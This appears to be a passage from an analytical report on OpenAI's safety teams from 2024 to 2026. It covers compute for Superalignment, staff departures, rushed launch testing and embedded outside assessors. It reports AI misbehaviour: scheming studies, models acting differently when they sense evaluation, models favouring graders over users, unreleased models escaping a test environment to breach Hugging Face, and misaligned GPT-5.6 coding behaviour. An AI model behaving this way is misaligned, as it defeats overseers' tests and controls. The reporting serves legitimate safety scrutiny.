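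The senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), described it as 20% of the company's computing resources for "research on AI safety", which is broader than the original promise about aligning superintelligence. Under that wording, OpenAI could count Safety Systems' research towards the pledge and meet it without giving more computing resources to long-term alignment.

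If deployment safety had crowded out Superalignment, Safety Systems should have received some of the compute that Superalignment was refused. Kahn does not report that it did. The compute could have gone to training the next model or running ChatGPT. Moderation models are usually small, so Safety Systems is unlikely to have received most of the compute.

Company politics may also have contributed. Five of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, Superalignment lost compute partly because Sutskever was no longer there to argue for it, which has little to do with Safety Systems.

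### The people who left

The best-known figure for staff losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff were left, a loss of nearly half (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had left, including John Schulman.

The estimate has limits. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months, both numbers are round, and it is unclear whom he counted as AGI safety staff or whether he included new hires. The estimate also covers only departures from OpenAI, so it doesn't show how many people moved to deployment safety. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects.

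OpenAI's change to Preparedness in July 2024 looks more like a transfer. Some critics objected to putting a team concerned with catastrophic risks under Safety Systems, which they saw as focused on the short term. But Preparedness mostly measured what OpenAI's newest models could do. Its work was closer to deployment safety than Superalignment's had been, so moving part of that work took little away from long-term alignment.

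In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, concluded that Leike and Sutskever would only have left if OpenAI had really given up on safety. Salib argued that OpenAI was the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk, because it had the best models to study and a good position from which to raise the alarm. Salib also argued that the two were not specialists defending an obsolete department, since they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

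The claim that OpenAI was the best place to be is the weak step in this argument. Leike went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. A researcher short of compute has a good reason to join a rival that offers more, even if the old employer still does some safety work.

OpenAI put Schulman in charge of alignment even though he said, according to The Decoder, that the company might want to slow down training and deployment if AGI came much sooner than expected. His appointment doesn't fit well with Yann LeCun's theory that the safety staff had marginalised themselves with extreme beliefs.

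There was a clash of cultures, though. Altman later told the New Yorker that he did not really fit with "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treated this remark as the reason so many researchers had left, but one remark is weak evidence for that. Altman also said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is not a firm commitment to long-term alignment.

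### Alignment research after 2024

OpenAI did keep publishing alignment research. Some of it was joint work with Apollo Research, an outside group that studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three results:

- The two organisations stress-tested training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming.
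- They showed that models behave differently depending on whether they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.
- They found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for, or over what OpenAI's leaders say they want.

The last result is close to the problem that Leike and Sutskever set out to solve. A coding agent that learns its grader only checks for certain tests may write programs that pass those tests and do nothing useful. A person can catch this in a short program but perhaps not in a month of work by a much more capable system.

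OpenAI published the work on models' awareness of being evaluated on its alignment research blog, which suggests that the research went on outside Safety Systems. This is good evidence that long-term alignment research continued after the Superalignment team closed. But a few publications cannot show whether the work had more or less compute and staff than before.

According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". The reply did not help OpenAI's case, but the company had been advertising jobs on its Alignment team in February 2026, so the representative either was badly informed or did not recognise the term.

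### Pressure from product launches

Leike's resignation thread is the most quoted evidence that products came before safety. He wrote that he had reached a "breaking point" over the company's core priorities, Quartz reported. His list of neglected subjects, which Silicon Republic quotes in full, is more revealing than his line about "shiny products". It includes monitoring, preparedness, security and adversarial robustness (making safeguards withstand attempts to break them) as well as superalignment.

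Leike wanted OpenAI to devote more resources to preparing for its next generations of models, and much of that preparation is deployment safety. He did not ask OpenAI to take those resources from Safety Systems. He complained that the company was putting products ahead of both deployment safety and long-term alignment.

Leike led a team that had been losing arguments over compute, so his account is not neutral. It carries more weight because David Robinson, from the deployment side, later said much the same. Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little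 room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

If OpenAI had been favouring deployment safety at the expense of alignment, Robinson should have benefited. Andrea Vallone's move from Safety Systems to Anthropic also shows that OpenAI was losing senior people who worked on deployment safety, though the move alone does not show why.

OpenAI reportedly rushed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024. The following year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had little time to test o3 and o4-mini compared with the earlier model o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought that more effort would have gotten better performance from the models. Testers are trying to find the worst a model can do, and a hurried test tends to underestimate it.

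OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. In its account of outside testing, it wrote that it had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 in areas including scheming, deception and offensive cybersecurity. Both sides may be right, since a company can commission more kinds of tests while leaving less time for each.

### Learning from launches

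OpenAI's more ambitious answer is that launching models is a way to make AI safer. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and said that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of current models and less theoretical work on future ones. But Altman and Brockman also promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales", according to the text reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

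OpenAI repeated the argument in its March 2025 post on safety and alignment. Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the cautious launch of GPT-2 in 2019, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

Learning from use works well when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because users report the answers, staff study them, and the next version does better. But it works badly if the first serious failure does irreversible damage. Robinson made this objection in his essay, arguing that fixing problems as they appear would stop working once AI systems act on their own.

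In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then froze or slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. So the company did learn from the failure, but only after another company's systems had been breached. Monitoring had been on Leike's list two years earlier. Because the models had not been released, a policy of learning from products in use could not have caught the problem first.

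### Can safety staff delay a launch?

In May 2024 Altman and Brockman wrote that they did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it was "ok" if this pushed back release dates. They did not say that the safety teams could impose a delay.

Altman already had the final say as chief executive, so the safety teams did not lose a veto when OpenAI moved them into research. They could still lose direct access to him, or some of their distance from the people whose models they judge. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from a little-known newsletter, made the objection about access, arguing that the July 2026 merger placed safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. That is correct on the organisation chart, since Safety Systems no longer answered directly to Altman.

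Chen argued that safety staff would get involved earlier, when problems are easier to fix. But early involvement does not guarantee independence. A safety researcher may find it harder to call a model unsafe if their manager is also responsible for finishing it.

The newsletter's main example was GPT-5.6. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, said publicly that the model could show "concerning forms of misaligned behaviors" when working as a coding agent, and the newsletter criticised OpenAI for responding with a reorganisation instead of slowing its releases. But the newsletter also reported that OpenAI released the model before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation cannot have caused the release.

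Safety concerns could evidently still stop a model after the merger. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and by early October it had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, according to The News International. It is less clear that safety concerns could stop a model in a quieter year, because OpenAI made both decisions soon after the Hugging Face attack, when the company was getting a great deal of outside attention.

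Staff also need to feel safe raising concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

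### The outside assessors

Outsiders could supply some of the independence that employees lack. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
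- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task), as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
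- Goodfire is examining models' internal workings to find problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog TheZvi, approved of all four choices of evaluator but thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem with a launch.

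OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The rules on publication are better. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, the new agreement lets OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

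Findings published under these rights could embarrass OpenAI into delaying a model, but only if they come out before its release. Apollo Research's work lasts four months, and OpenAI has been shortening the gap between releases, so a report on one model may not appear until after the next one is released.
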